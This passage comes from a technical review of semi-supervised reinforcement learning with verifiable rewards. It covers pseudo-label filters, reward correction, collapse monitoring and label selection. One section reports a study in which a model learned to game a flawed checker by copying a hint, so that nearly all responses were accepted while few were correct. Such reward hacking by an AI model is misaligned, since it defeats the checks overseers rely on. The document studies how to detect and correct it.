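| 70% | 38.4 | 39.8 |
| 100% | 39.2 | 39.2 |

TRAPO did better than random selection at every share below 100%, but at 70% it was only 0.4 points above the labels-only result. Neither test includes the obvious baseline of admitting the problems with the largest vote share, perhaps with a threshold set using the labels, so it is unclear whether trajectories add anything to that.

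Zhu and colleagues compared the two filters with 10% of the problems labelled. Their baseline is plain mixing with majority votes.

| Model | Plain mixing | TRAPO | GeoMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.2 | 43.8 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.6 | 48.3 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40.8 | 39.1 | 45.3 |

GeoMin won clearly on all three models. TRAPO had beaten plain majority-vote mixing by 3.4 points in its own paper's main test, but here it was less than a point ahead on two models and behind on the third.

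On Qwen3-8B-Base, TRAPO had a precision of 81.8% and a recall of 12.3%, while GeoMin had a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 88.5%. Suppose that 700 votes out of 1,000 are right. TRAPO would admit about 86 right votes and 19 wrong ones, and GeoMin would admit about 620 right votes and 73 wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues attribute TRAPO's low recall to its requirement that progress on each problem follow the average, because progress on a single problem often fluctuates even when the vote is right.

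There may be a simpler reason. TRAPO's top-10% condition alone would admit about 100 votes out of 1,000, which is very close to the 105 admitted. Yang and colleagues found that admitting 10% worked less well than admitting 30%, so Zhu and colleagues may have tested trajectory matching in a needlessly strict form.

GeoMin's lead over TRAPO also comes from more than its filter. On Qwen3-8B-Base, its reweighted training on labelled problems alone reaches 46.2, already 2.4 points above TRAPO. The filtered unlabelled problems add the remaining 1.7 points of the lead. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the filters in isolation, either by putting TRAPO's selection rule into GeoMin's second stage or by giving both methods the same first stage.

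The TRAPO and GeoMin papers share most of their authors, including the first two, who appear in reverse order. The team presumably knew how to run TRAPO well, but it also had a reason to want GeoMin to win, so a test by another group would be useful. Apart from accuracy, GeoMin has the advantage of speed, reaching its best checkpoint in 13.4 hours, against 28.7 hours for TRAPO. During its warm-up, TRAPO has to generate rollouts for unlabelled problems that are not yet used in any update.

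### Training a separate checker

Both filters use by-products of training. A more direct approach is to train a second model to judge whether a solution is correct. Kato, Chu and colleagues did this in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026), using 200 labelled problems from Orca-Math, a collection of mathematical word problems. They argue that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so a few hundred examples may be enough to train the second model.

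Kato and colleagues first had their generator, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, write a solution to each labelled problem. The reference answers showed which solutions were right. They then trained a copy of the same model, the checker, to read a problem with its solution and output "true" or "false". Next, the generator solved 100,000 unlabelled problems, and the checker judged the solutions. Kato and colleagues kept the solutions that the checker called true with low entropy in its output. For instance, a checker that puts 95% of its probability on "true" and 5% on "false" has an entropy of 0.20, compared with 0.67 for a 60–40 split. Finally, they trained the generator to imitate the solutions they had kept.

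| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| 200 labelled problems | 26.6% |
| 200 labelled problems and 2,911 filtered solutions | 30.1% |
| 3,000 labelled problems | 30.6% |

On these figures, the filter made 200 labels nearly as useful as 3,000. However, Kato and colleagues also used 500 labelled validation problems to decide when to stop training both the checker and the generator. With those included, the totals are 700 and 3,500 labels, so the reduction is fivefold rather than fifteenfold. The test set has only 500 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the 3.5-point gain is promising but uncertain.

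The filter kept only the most confident 10% of the solutions that the checker marked as true, fewer than 3% of the 100,000. Such strict filtering is practical when unlabelled problems are very easy to get, but it would have left fewer than 90 examples from a pool of 3,000.

The experiment also did not use reinforcement learning. The checker judged a fixed set of solutions from the original generator, and finished before the generator changed. Kato and colleagues suggest that their checker could support methods such as GRPO. In those methods, it would have to judge solutions from a model that changes at every step, and if its verdicts served as the reward, training would favour solutions it wrongly accepted.

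### Newer rules and business data

*DE-Venus*, a software framework from the team that developed both filters, includes TraPO v2, a revised version of TraPO. Yang and colleagues describe it as testing the unlabelled pool at intervals and promoting a problem only if its majority answer has a high and rising pass rate and has stayed the same over recent tests.

The revision deals with two of the weaknesses above. A wrong answer that holds a constant 90% of the vote now fails because its share is not growing, and a problem whose majority answer keeps changing also fails. A wrong answer whose share of the vote grows steadily still passes. The description also includes no comparison with labelled trajectories, so the labels seem to affect the decision only through the warm-up, and perhaps through the choice of cut-offs.

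The most practical test in *DE-Venus* is assigning an online lender's customers to credit-limit bands. Yang and colleagues had 500 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones. They published only relative scores, setting the score from training on the labelled cases at 100.

| Training method | Relative score |
|---|---|
| Labelled cases only | 100 |
| Unlabelled cases added with majority votes | 97 |
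| Unlabelled cases added with an entropy reward | 97 |
| Unlabelled cases added with TRAPO | 111 |
| Unlabelled cases added with GeoMin | 114 |

All five methods used the same 500 labels, and the unlabelled cases helped only when a filter selected them. This agrees with the results in mathematics, on a quite different task. But an index doesn't show the absolute size of the effect, since a rise from 100 to 114 could mean an improvement from 50% to 57% or from 20% to 22.8%. GeoMin's score again includes the benefit of its special treatment of labelled cases.

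Trajectories did less well in a second business test, which trained a medical assistant to respond with empathy. The rewards came from written scoring guides, some of them ambiguous. Yang and colleagues kept only the 5,374 of 7,504 examples whose reward rose between the first two epochs, on the theory that a falling or constant reward indicates an unreliable guide. On a scale where the untrained model scores 100, the model trained on all the examples scored 104.6 and the one trained on the filtered set scored 102.7. The filter cut the training data by 28%, but there is no sign that the examples it removed were harmful. Training on a random 72% of the examples would have shown whether the filter chose better than chance.

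*DE-Venus* also uses trajectories to repair a labelled set that contains errors. Its online label refinement replaces a label with the model's majority answer if that answer is gaining votes and has been the majority answer for some time. Yang and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base with false labels made from the model's own wrong answers, which resemble wrong votes. With half the labels false, refinement improved the mathematics average by 6.4 points. With 90% false, performance fell sharply with or without it. Trajectories can evidently help separate right answers from the model's own errors, but less so when most labels are wrong.

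The framework's mathematics comparison repeats GeoMin's original setup and scores, so it does not count as a second confirmation. It lists the fully supervised model's general-reasoning average as 69.0, below GeoMin's 69.5. But the individual scores in the GeoMin paper average 70.0 for that model, which puts GeoMin slightly behind.

### How a filter can fail as the model changes

A filter that learns to recognise correct votes at one stage of training may become less accurate as the model changes. In *DE-Venus*, Yang and colleagues warn that the reliability of a self-generated reward may shift as the model develops. GeoMin accounts for such changes by updating its two groups of hidden states at every step, using the labelled rollouts in the batch.

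However, the reference may update slowly. Zhu and colleagues weight new rollouts according to their share of all labelled rollouts so far. If the weight equals that share, the running average counts every past rollout equally. The first stage uses 100 batches of 128 labelled problems, or 12,800 in total. If a tenth of each later batch is labelled, the next 300 steps add only about 3,800 more. Even at the end of training, about three quarters of the average would still describe the model as it was in the first stage. This keeps the reference stable, but a new kind of error would take a long time to show up in it.

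The labelled problems also become less representative of the unlabelled ones as the model trains on them. After several epochs, the model may have memorised many of their answers. Their pass rates then rise faster than those of comparable unlabelled problems, leaving few new examples of incorrect work. A filter calibrated on them may learn to recognise familiar problems instead of correct reasoning.

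Neither TRAPO nor GeoMin has an absolute standard that would let it reject everything. TRAPO always admits the top 10%, however poor the votes are. GeoMin's mixture model will generally divide the scores into a higher and a lower group even if nearly all the votes are wrong. In a collapse, both filters would probably keep admitting some votes when the right response would be to stop using them.

TRAPO's similarity measure, as printed, might fail to detect collapse. Suppose the trusted pass rates fall from 0.6 to 0.5, 0.3 and then 0.1, while agreement on an unlabelled problem rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.8 and then 1.0. The model is getting worse on problems with known answers and more confident on one without, which is the pattern of collapse. The cosine similarity between the two sequences is still 0.74, well above the threshold.

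Mistakes can also enter the reference itself, because TRAPO adds the trajectories of admitted problems to its trusted set. With 1,000 labelled problems and 30% of 3,000 unlabelled ones admitted, nearly half of the set would be pseudo pass rates. TraPO v2 can also write a promoted problem into the next round's dataset, where training treats its pseudo-label as trusted. A wrong promotion then outlasts the model that caused it, although *DE-Venus* keeps a record of the changes.

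Wrong votes that pass a filter may be more coherent than wrong votes in general, because they have all passed the same test. In the earlier example, errors on 40% of problems gave a floor on misdirection of 0.40. A filter with GeoMin's precision leaves errors on 10.5% of the admitted problems, which would lower the floor to about 0.11 if the errors were otherwise unchanged. But if the remaining errors were about 15 times as coherent, the floor would return to 0.40. Such a large increase may well not happen, but precision alone cannot rule it out, and neither team measured the coherence of the errors that its filter admitted.

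In Yang and colleagues' training curves for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, label-free training collapsed within tens of steps, whereas TRAPO kept improving much as fully supervised training did. This shows that labels and filtering together can prevent an early collapse, but it does not separate their effects because the comparison leaves out plain mixing.

A trainer can check directly whether a filter is deteriorating by holding back some labelled problems from the updates and passing them through the filter as if they had no labels. Of 100 such problems, a filter like GeoMin might admit around 70. If its true precision were 90%, the precision estimated from those 70 would have a standard error of about 3.6 points. A fall from 90% to 70% would stand out, but a fall to 85% would be hard to tell from chance.

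## Can a few labels correct the self-generated reward or warn of collapse?

A filter checks votes one at a time, but labels can also measure the average error in the self-generated reward. A few hundred labels are enough to detect a serious decline. Correcting the reward is harder because it requires knowing which way the errors push the model as well as how common they are.

### Measuring the average error

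Suppose a trainer wants to know a model's accuracy on a large pool of problems. Let $f$ be the average self-generated reward of the rollouts for a problem, and $Y$ the share of those rollouts that are correct. With $N$ unlabelled and $n$ labelled problems, the difference estimator is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j-f_j).$$

Suppose the self-generated reward averages 0.75 on 10,000 unlabelled problems. On 200 labelled problems, it averages 0.74 while true accuracy is 0.58, so it overstates accuracy by 0.16. Subtracting this from the unlabelled average gives a corrected accuracy estimate of $0.75-0.16=0.59$.

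If the labelled problems are a random draw from the same pool, $f$ has the same expected value in both sums and cancels. What remains is the expected value of $Y$, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the self-generated reward is. Its variance has one term for each sample:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}.$$

The labelled problems alone would give a variance of $\sigma_Y^2/n$. If the standard deviations across problems are 0.4 for $Y$, 0.2 for $f$ and 0.3 for the difference, the standard error falls from 2.8 points to 2.1. Matching that with labels alone would take about 350 labelled problems.

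*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea from averages to quantiles and regression coefficients, with confidence intervals that stay valid for any predictor. It traces the idea to survey sampling and methods for missing data. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applies the same form of estimate to learning from logged decisions and credits it to Cassel and colleagues (1976). "Doubly robust" means that the estimate is accurate if either the predictions or the sampling probabilities are. A trainer who draws the labelled problems at random knows the probabilities, so the estimate is accurate even if the predictions are poor.

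Poor predictions can still add noise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to multiply $f$ by a weight $\lambda$ in both sums. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and a well-chosen weight makes the variance no larger than with labels alone. The gain is often modest. Divekar combined 30 human annotations with a language model's judgements and cut the standard error of a ranking measure from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as 18 extra annotations would. In a fully collapsed model there is no gain, because $f$ is 1 on every problem and cancels exactly, leaving only the accuracy on the labelled problems.

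### From an average to an update

The same correction can apply to a training loss. With 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems, plain mixing replaces a quarter of the pseudo-labels with true labels, which removes a quarter of the average pseudo-label error. *Doubly Robust Self-Training* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) averages the correction over the labelled problems alone, which makes it four times as large here and removes the whole error in expectation. The paper proves that plain mixing can leave a bias that no amount of data removes. Its method also outperformed standard self-training in image classification and in detecting objects in driving scenes.

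For reinforcement learning, the corresponding update would be

$$\hat G=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i^{\text{self}}+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(g_j^{\text{verified}}-g_j^{\text{self}}\bigr),$$

where $g$ is a problem's gradient under each reward. None of the semi-supervised RLVR methods described so far uses this update. The nearest relatives work with preferences between responses. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, for instance, develop two methods that use human feedback to remove the bias of preference labels from a language model.

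A rough calculation suggests why the update may be unattractive in RLVR. Suppose again that the vote is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of problems, with errors of size $s_e$ and coherence $\rho_e$. Leaving the average error in place costs a squared bias of $\varepsilon^2s_e^2\rho_e$. Estimating it from $n$ labelled problems adds noise with a variance of about $\varepsilon s_e^2/n$. The correction therefore pays only if

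$$n>\frac{1}{\varepsilon\,\rho_e}.$$

With 40% of votes wrong and the coherence of 0.0002 that Wilson and colleagues measured early in training, this takes 12,500 labelled problems in every update. If the errors became as coherent as verified gradients, at about 0.02, it would take 125. The correction would mostly add noise while wrong votes are harmless, but could start to help when they become dangerous. Averaging the correction over several updates would lower the number of labels needed in each, as long as the errors did not change.

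Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that labels can correct an error that many problems share. They trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits in a sequence, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint that was correct only in those two digits, so copying the hint earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct.

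Moya and colleagues then audited some of the accepted responses, which means that they obtained the true verdict on each. They computed the gradient $\nabla p_H$ of the probability of the wrong responses found in this way, and added

$$u=-\lambda P_\perp\nabla p_H$$

to the update, where $P_\perp$ removes the part of the gradient along the reward's own gradient. To first order, the correction leaves the growth of the reward alone and shifts probability from wrong accepted responses to right ones. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

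The method's guarantee assumes that the audits cover all the wrong responses that the checker accepts. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses was probably enough here because nearly all the errors came from copying the hint. That is a large budget if a person must judge each response. The checker also stayed fixed, whereas a majority vote changes with the model.

### Correcting for error rates

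A cheaper approach uses labels to estimate just two numbers: the probability $\rho^+$ that a wrong rollout earns the reward and the probability $\rho^-$ that a correct one does not. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

With $\rho^+=0.2$ and $\rho^-=0.3$, a reward of 1 becomes 1.6 and 0 becomes −0.4. A correct rollout then earns $0.7\times1.6-0.3\times0.4=1$ on average, and a wrong one earns $0.2\times1.6-0.8\times0.4=0$. *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also models a faulty checker by these two rates and derives an unbiased reward.

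GRPO cancels this correction completely, because scaling and shifting all the rewards in a group equally leaves every advantage unchanged. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the denominator of the advantage with an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have. Dr.GRPO omits the division, so the correction multiplies every advantage by $1/(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)$, which is 2 in the example. This makes the update larger without changing its direction, and Wilson and colleagues note that an optimiser that adapts its step size largely cancels a constant factor. The correction then mainly weakens, relative to the reward, the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Lowering the penalty's coefficient would do the same without any labels.

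The correction still raised accuracy in all 22 Dr.GRPO comparisons. El Mansouri and colleagues tested it with simulated errors and with three reward models, networks trained to score responses. The largest gain with a real reward model was from 52.5% to 59.2%, for Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

The size of the gains is less certain. One GRPO test corrected the rewards but kept the ordinary denominator, which leaves the advantages unchanged and so should not have affected accuracy. With one reward model, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%, and with another it rose from 72.4% to 73.1%. The fall more likely reflects variation between runs than a need for both parts of the correction, which is how El Mansouri and colleagues interpret it. With both reward models, the full correction gained about three points over no correction, which is no larger than that variation.

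They estimated the rates from 20% of the training set, or about 1,494 examples. Their bound guarantees only that the estimated scale factor $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ is within about 0.11 of the true value, but the bound is very cautious. For the noisier of the two mathematics reward models, with rates of 0.216 and 0.324, the standard error is 0.023, and it would be 0.062 with 100 right and 100 wrong answers. But they made the wrong answers by altering numbers in correct ones. A model's own mistakes may be more convincing, so the true $\rho^+$ could be higher.

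A single pair of error rates, $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$, is enough if errors occur at random, regardless of the problem. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive that such errors mainly slow learning when $\rho^++\rho^-<1$. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests this prediction on two small models with artificial errors and finds that the accuracy gap persists even with many more rollouts per problem, so in practice a slower run may never catch up.

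Majority voting violates the assumption because its errors affect all of a problem's rollouts together. Every rollout gets the right reward when the vote is right, but every correct rollout loses its reward when the vote is wrong. Error rates averaged over the pool describe neither case. Correcting the reward with these rates also doesn't fix a wrong vote, since $\hat r$ still ranks the majority answer above the others whenever $\rho^++\rho^-<1$.

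*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points to another reason why equal error rates can mislead. A label affects training only if some rollout reaches the labeled answer. A clerical error in an answer key may produce an answer that the model never gives, in which case correct rollouts just go unrewarded, whereas a wrong majority vote always rewards a wrong answer that the model gives often.

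Detecting a wrong vote is only part of correcting it. A full correction also requires identifying the right answer, which can't be done from an error rate. *TRUER* (2026) gives the example of 32 rollouts in which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 give other wrong answers. Withdrawing the reward from the 18 leaves every rollout with zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the update. Reversing the vote would reward the 4 other wrong rollouts along with the 10 correct ones.

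The best weight for an uncertain vote depends on whether any rollout is correct when the vote is wrong. Suppose such votes are right with probability $q$. If a wrong vote means that no rollout is correct, the expected verified advantage is $q$ times the voted one, and Wang and colleagues use this weight. But if the rollouts contain just two answers and one must be correct, a wrong vote reverses the sign of every advantage, and the best weight is $2q-1$. At $q=0.6$ the two weights are 0.6 and 0.2, so using $q$ can give an uncertain vote three times the weight it should have.

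Estimating reliability separately for different kinds of problems is a reasonable compromise, but each estimate rests on fewer labels. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) takes this approach, using a sliding window to average accuracy over problems in a small labelled set that have similar values of a signal from the model. If 100 labels are split evenly across five groups, the estimate for a group with 70% accuracy has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

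### Knowing when to stop

Monitoring is less demanding than correcting the reward, because the labels only have to show that something has gone wrong. If 70% of pseudo-labels are right, a random sample of 100 verified labels estimates that share with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/100}$, or 4.6 percentage points. Quadrupling the sample to 400 halves the standard error to 2.3 points.

Reusing the same monitoring problems makes a change in accuracy easier to detect. Suppose accuracy on 100 problems falls from 70% to 60% because 15 votes turn wrong and five turn right. The 10-point change has a standard error of 4.4 points. If the second measurement used 100 new problems, the standard error would be 6.7 points.

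Shafayat and colleagues demonstrated early stopping with 1% of their 17,398 competition problems, or about 174 labels. Accuracy on these problems peaked at almost the same training step as accuracy on the other test sets, so the model was still close to its best on those sets at that step. This small number of labels was enough because accuracy later fell steeply. A slow decline of two or three points would have been within the noise.

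A trainer can recognise a peak only after passing it, so early stopping also requires saving checkpoints and wastes some computation. It keeps the best model the run has produced but does not improve it.

The most direct warning sign is drift, the gap between self-generated reward and accuracy on the labelled problems. Drift is the difference estimator's correction term $Y-f$ with its sign reversed. If the reward rises from 0.75 to 0.90 while accuracy stays at 0.60, the gap doubles from 0.15 to 0.30 before accuracy has fallen.

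Moya and colleagues prove that one cannot in general tell which accepted answers are wrong from a complete training record, even one with every response, reward and gradient. The record would look the same if a different set of the accepted answers were correct, because the checker's rewards would not change. The same reasoning applies to majority votes, which also do not use correct answers. However, this is a worst-case result. A trainer who sees the answer 0 to every problem can reasonably suspect collapse without labels, because varied problems rarely share one answer. This clue is missing when the error varies from problem to problem.

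### Which labels can measure

Labelled problems give a reliable measurement of the self-generated reward only if the model behaves similarly on labelled and unlabelled problems. Training on the labels soon ends this similarity, because the model's votes on the labelled problems become correct and unanimous, and the correction $Y-f$ falls to zero. The difference estimator then returns the self-generated average unchanged, no matter how wrong it is on the unlabelled problems. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore assume a predictor that is independent of the labelled data.

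Whether to train on the labelled problems used for monitoring depends on what the trainer wants to measure. They should stay out of training entirely if the aim is to estimate accuracy on new problems, as in early stopping. To estimate the error on the unlabelled training pool, it is better to leave them in the pool, reward the model's answers by vote as for the other problems, and hide their labels from the training algorithm. Votes tend to become more unanimous on problems the model has trained on, and held-out problems wouldn't show this effect.

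Choosing problems by difficulty also distorts the measurement. Suppose 80% of the problems in a pool are easy, with 80% of votes right, and 20% are hard, with 30% right. Overall accuracy is 70%, but 50 labels from each group would give a raw average of 55%. A trainer relying on that average could stop a healthy run or shrink the reward too much.

The remedy is to give each label a weight of one over the probability of choosing its problem. If $\pi_j$ is that probability and the pool holds $M$ problems in total, the correction term becomes

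$$\frac1M\sum_{j\ \text{labelled}}\frac{Y_j-f_j}{\pi_j},$$

and the average of $f$ then runs over the whole pool. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) weights its correction by sampling probabilities in the same way. In the example, reweighting restores the estimate of 70%, with a standard error of 4.7 points. With 20 easy and 80 hard problems, the estimate would still be unbiased but its standard error would rise to 7.2 points, because 20 labels would have to represent four fifths of the pool.

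Reweighting works only if the trainer knows each problem's probability of being labelled and none of these probabilities is zero. Always labelling the problems the model is most uncertain about gives no information about errors where it is confident, and a collapsing model is confident about nearly everything. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) avoids this by randomly deciding whether to query a human about each item, with a probability set in advance. A trainer can do the same and still favour difficult problems, or set aside a small random sample for measurement and freely choose which other problems to label.

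## Which problems should be labelled when the budget is fixed?

Labels not reserved for measurement help most on problems where the model's vote is wrong but at least one rollout is right. On these problems, the label reverses a harmful update, and there is a correct rollout to reinforce. CARE, from Wang and colleagues, is the best-tested method for predicting which problems these are, though much of its lead over other rules comes from discarding doubtful problems rather than from choosing well which problems to label.

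### Choosing after the model has answered

Wang and colleagues request labels during training, after the model has answered each batch. In the main experiments, their budget covers an average of 20% of each batch. Waiting for the rollouts lets them choose problems based on the model's current answers, since a vote that was right on the first pass through the data may be wrong on the second.

To measure what a label would change, they compare the two sets of advantages that it could give a problem's rollouts. If $A_i$ lists the advantages under the verified label and $\tilde A_i$ those under the pseudo-label, the corrective advantage gap is the distance between them:

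$$s_i=\lVert A_i-\tilde A_i\rVert_2 .$$

In the earlier problem, five of the eight rollouts end in 12 and three in 15. If 15 is correct, the label changes the advantage of each "12" from +0.77 to −0.77 and of each "15" from −1.29 to +1.29. The squared changes add up to 32, so the gap is $\sqrt{32}\approx5.66$. This is the largest gap possible with eight rollouts, because GRPO scales each list of advantages to length $\sqrt8$, and two lists of that length are furthest apart when they point in opposite directions.

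Other cases give smaller gaps. In each row below, five of the eight rollouts answer 12.

| The other three answers | Correct answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15, 15, 15 | 12 | 0 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 20 | 2.83 |
| 15, 9, 7 | 15 | 4.88 |
| 15, 15, 15 | 15 | 5.66 |

If a wrong answer takes $m$ of $G$ votes and $k\ge1$ of the other rollouts are right, the gap works out as

$$s=\sqrt{2G\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{mk}{(G-m)(G-k)}}\right)} .$$

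With eight rollouts, the gap is always between 4 and 5.66 when the majority vote is wrong but at least one rollout is correct. Ranking problems by gap therefore places these above problems where the vote is wrong and no rollout is correct. In the latter, a label can only cancel the update. A lopsided vote does not lower the gap. If seven rollouts give the same wrong answer and the eighth is right, the gap is 5.66, the maximum.

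### What the gap implies for the gradient

Wang and colleagues also prove that a large gap limits how well the pseudo-label's gradient can agree with the verified one. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients for one problem, then

$$\cos\theta\le 1-\frac{2}{4\kappa G/s^2-(\kappa-1)} .$$

The number $\kappa\ge1$ depends on the rollouts' gradients. Each rollout's gradient is the direction that makes it more likely, and the update weights these gradients by the advantages. Advantage vectors of equal length can produce updates of different lengths, and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest squared length to the smallest. The theorem assumes that the rollouts come from the current model and that no rollout's gradient is a linear combination of the others.

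If $\kappa=1$, the bound is exact and becomes $\cos\theta=1-s^2/2G$. A gap of 4.88 then gives a cosine of −0.49, so the vote pushes the model partly backwards. With $\kappa=10$, the same gap guarantees only that the cosine is at most 0.55, and with $\kappa=100$ at most 0.94, which rules out very little. Two identical rollouts violate the assumption, and such repeats become more common as a model sharpens. At the maximum gap, the cosine is −1 regardless of the geometry, because the label reverses every advantage.

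The theorem also applies to each problem separately, so it cannot show how coherent the errors on different problems are. The case for the gap therefore rests mainly on experiments.

In one such experiment, Wang and colleagues labelled only problems whose vote was wrong and compared ways of choosing among them. Choosing the problems with the largest gaps improved accuracy most and largely prevented collapse. Choosing at random, by answer entropy or by low response probability did not prevent collapse. A likely reason is that problems chosen by gap more often had a correct rollout to reinforce.

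### How CARE estimates the gap

Computing the true gap requires the correct answer, so the true gap can only be used for diagnosis. CARE predicts it from features already available in the rollouts: the share of readable answers, the sizes of the groups of matching answers, the length of each response, and the model's final-layer hidden states at the end of the problem and of each response. Two small neural networks take these features as input.

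A reliability classifier estimates the probability that each problem's vote is right. CARE keeps the problems with the highest estimates and trains on their votes, scaling each advantage by the estimated probability. The trainer manually sets the share of problems to keep.

For the remaining problems, a gap classifier estimates how many of the rollouts outside the majority are right. This is the only unknown needed to compute the gap, since the vote counts are already known. The classifier gives a probability to each possible number, and CARE averages the corresponding gaps, weighted by these probabilities. In the five-to-three example, if the vote is wrong, either none or all three of the minority rollouts are right. If the classifier gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the expected gap is $0.4\times2.83+0.6\times5.66\approx4.53$. CARE requests labels for the problems with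 the largest expected gaps and drops the rest from the update.

CARE drops most of each batch. In the mathematics runs on the 4B and 8B models, it kept 25% of the problems, so in a batch of 64 it keeps 16, labels about 13 and drops about 35. On the 1.7B model, where the reliability classifier was less accurate, it kept only 10%, so it drops about 45.

Both classifiers learn during the run from newly labelled problems and a buffer of recent ones. CARE keeps no votes at first, which gives the classifiers time to learn. After that, every label goes to a problem whose vote the reliability classifier has rated relatively low. The classifier never receives the answers to the problems it rates highest, so a confident error shared by many problems could stay among the kept votes. CARE's runs remained stable, but labelling a few randomly chosen kept problems would help guard against such errors.

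### Results with a 20% budget

Wang and colleagues compared CARE with simpler rules on their three Qwen3 models, averaging accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| How the labels were chosen | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy of the answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| Lowest response probability | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| Largest true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
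| All problems labelled | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Selecting problems by entropy or probability worked about as well as selecting them at random, with differences of at most 1.5 points. CARE closed 71%, 55% and 88% of the gap between label-free voting and full labelling on the three models.

Runs that used an estimate of the gap did better than runs that used the true gap, because the latter still trained on votes for all the unlabelled problems. Suppose the vote is wrong on 26 of 64 problems. Thirteen well-placed labels correct half of those errors, but the other 13 wrong votes stay in the update. CARE keeps only 16 votes, and if 90% of them are right, fewer than two are wrong.

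### Choosing well or dropping the rest

Comparing CARE with selection by the true gap gives a rough idea of how much each part of CARE contributes. Choosing by true gap instead of at random changed the score by −0.1, +2.8 and +4.0 points on the three models. CARE added another 2.9, 2.1 and 4.1 points, and on the smallest model this was the whole improvement over random selection. An estimated gap can hardly identify large gaps better than the true gap does, so the further gain probably comes from how CARE treats the unlabelled problems.

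Dropping the unlabelled problems improved the runs with labels chosen by entropy, probability or true gap, as it had the runs with random labels. CARE did better than most, but not all, of these labels-only runs. A team that does not want to build classifiers could therefore get much of the benefit by training only on the problems it chose to label.

Ablations that remove one part of CARE at a time show that the choice of which problems to label still matters. Accuracy fell when the trainer labelled problems at random from those the reliability classifier had not selected. It also fell on every model when CARE used no votes, so the kept votes help beyond the labels alone. Predicting the gap directly also worked less well than predicting the number of correct minority rollouts.

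The combined effect of choosing which problems to label and dropping votes is clearer on the logic puzzles. There, CARE kept none of the 1.7B model's votes, so it trained on labelled problems only. It scored 21.0, compared with 20.9 when every problem had a label and 6.4 when labels on randomly chosen problems were mixed with votes. On the 4B model, choosing problems by true gap raised the score from 29.6 with random choice to 71.4, without dropping any votes. Choosing well can evidently help far more on some tasks than it did in mathematics.

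In a further diagnostic run, Wang and colleagues used the true gap to reduce the advantages from wrong votes almost to zero while leaving those from correct votes unchanged. On most models, this performed nearly as well as full labelling. The result indicates how much CARE might still gain from better classifiers.

### Why uncertainty is an unreliable guide

Active learning, the study of which examples to label, often starts with the examples a model is least sure about. With majority votes, this can select the wrong problems. Eight rollouts with eight different answers have the highest possible entropy, but all of the answers may be wrong. A seven-to-one vote has low entropy, but the gap is largest if the single dissenting rollout is right.

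Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn More with Less*, also found that the usual rules for selecting problems gave no advantage over random selection. They trained a 0.5B model on 10% of the MATH problems, with labels for all the selected problems, and repeated each run with five random seeds. Random selection reached 31.0%. Selection by perplexity, which is high when a model gives its own text a low probability, reached 30.8%, and two methods of choosing a varied set reached 30.4% and 31.1%. Training on the full set reached 33.2%.

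Their alternative favours problems on which the model's uncertainty agrees with its errors. For $K$ rollouts, of which $K_1$ are right and $K_0$ wrong, they compute the correlation between perplexity and correctness:

$$r=\frac{\bar U_1-\bar U_0}{s_K}\sqrt{\frac{K_0K_1}{K^2}},$$

where $\bar U_1$ and $\bar U_0$ are the mean perplexities of right and wrong rollouts and $s_K$ is the standard deviation over all of them. If four right rollouts have a perplexity of 1.2 and four wrong ones 1.6, then $r=-1$, and the problem is an ideal candidate. Yi and colleagues argue that a right answer which the model considered improbable produces an unusually large gradient and makes training less stable.

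Selecting 30% of MATH in advance by this rule brought Qwen2.5-7B to 72.1%, against 70.8% for a random 30% and 73.2% for the full set. A version that selects within each batch during training reached 72.9%, against 68.2% for random selection. As it stands, the rule reduces the amount of training data but not the number of labels, although Yi and colleagues present it as a way to reduce annotation. Computing the correlation requires knowing which rollouts are correct, and the batch version uses verified advantages, so both need an answer to every candidate problem.

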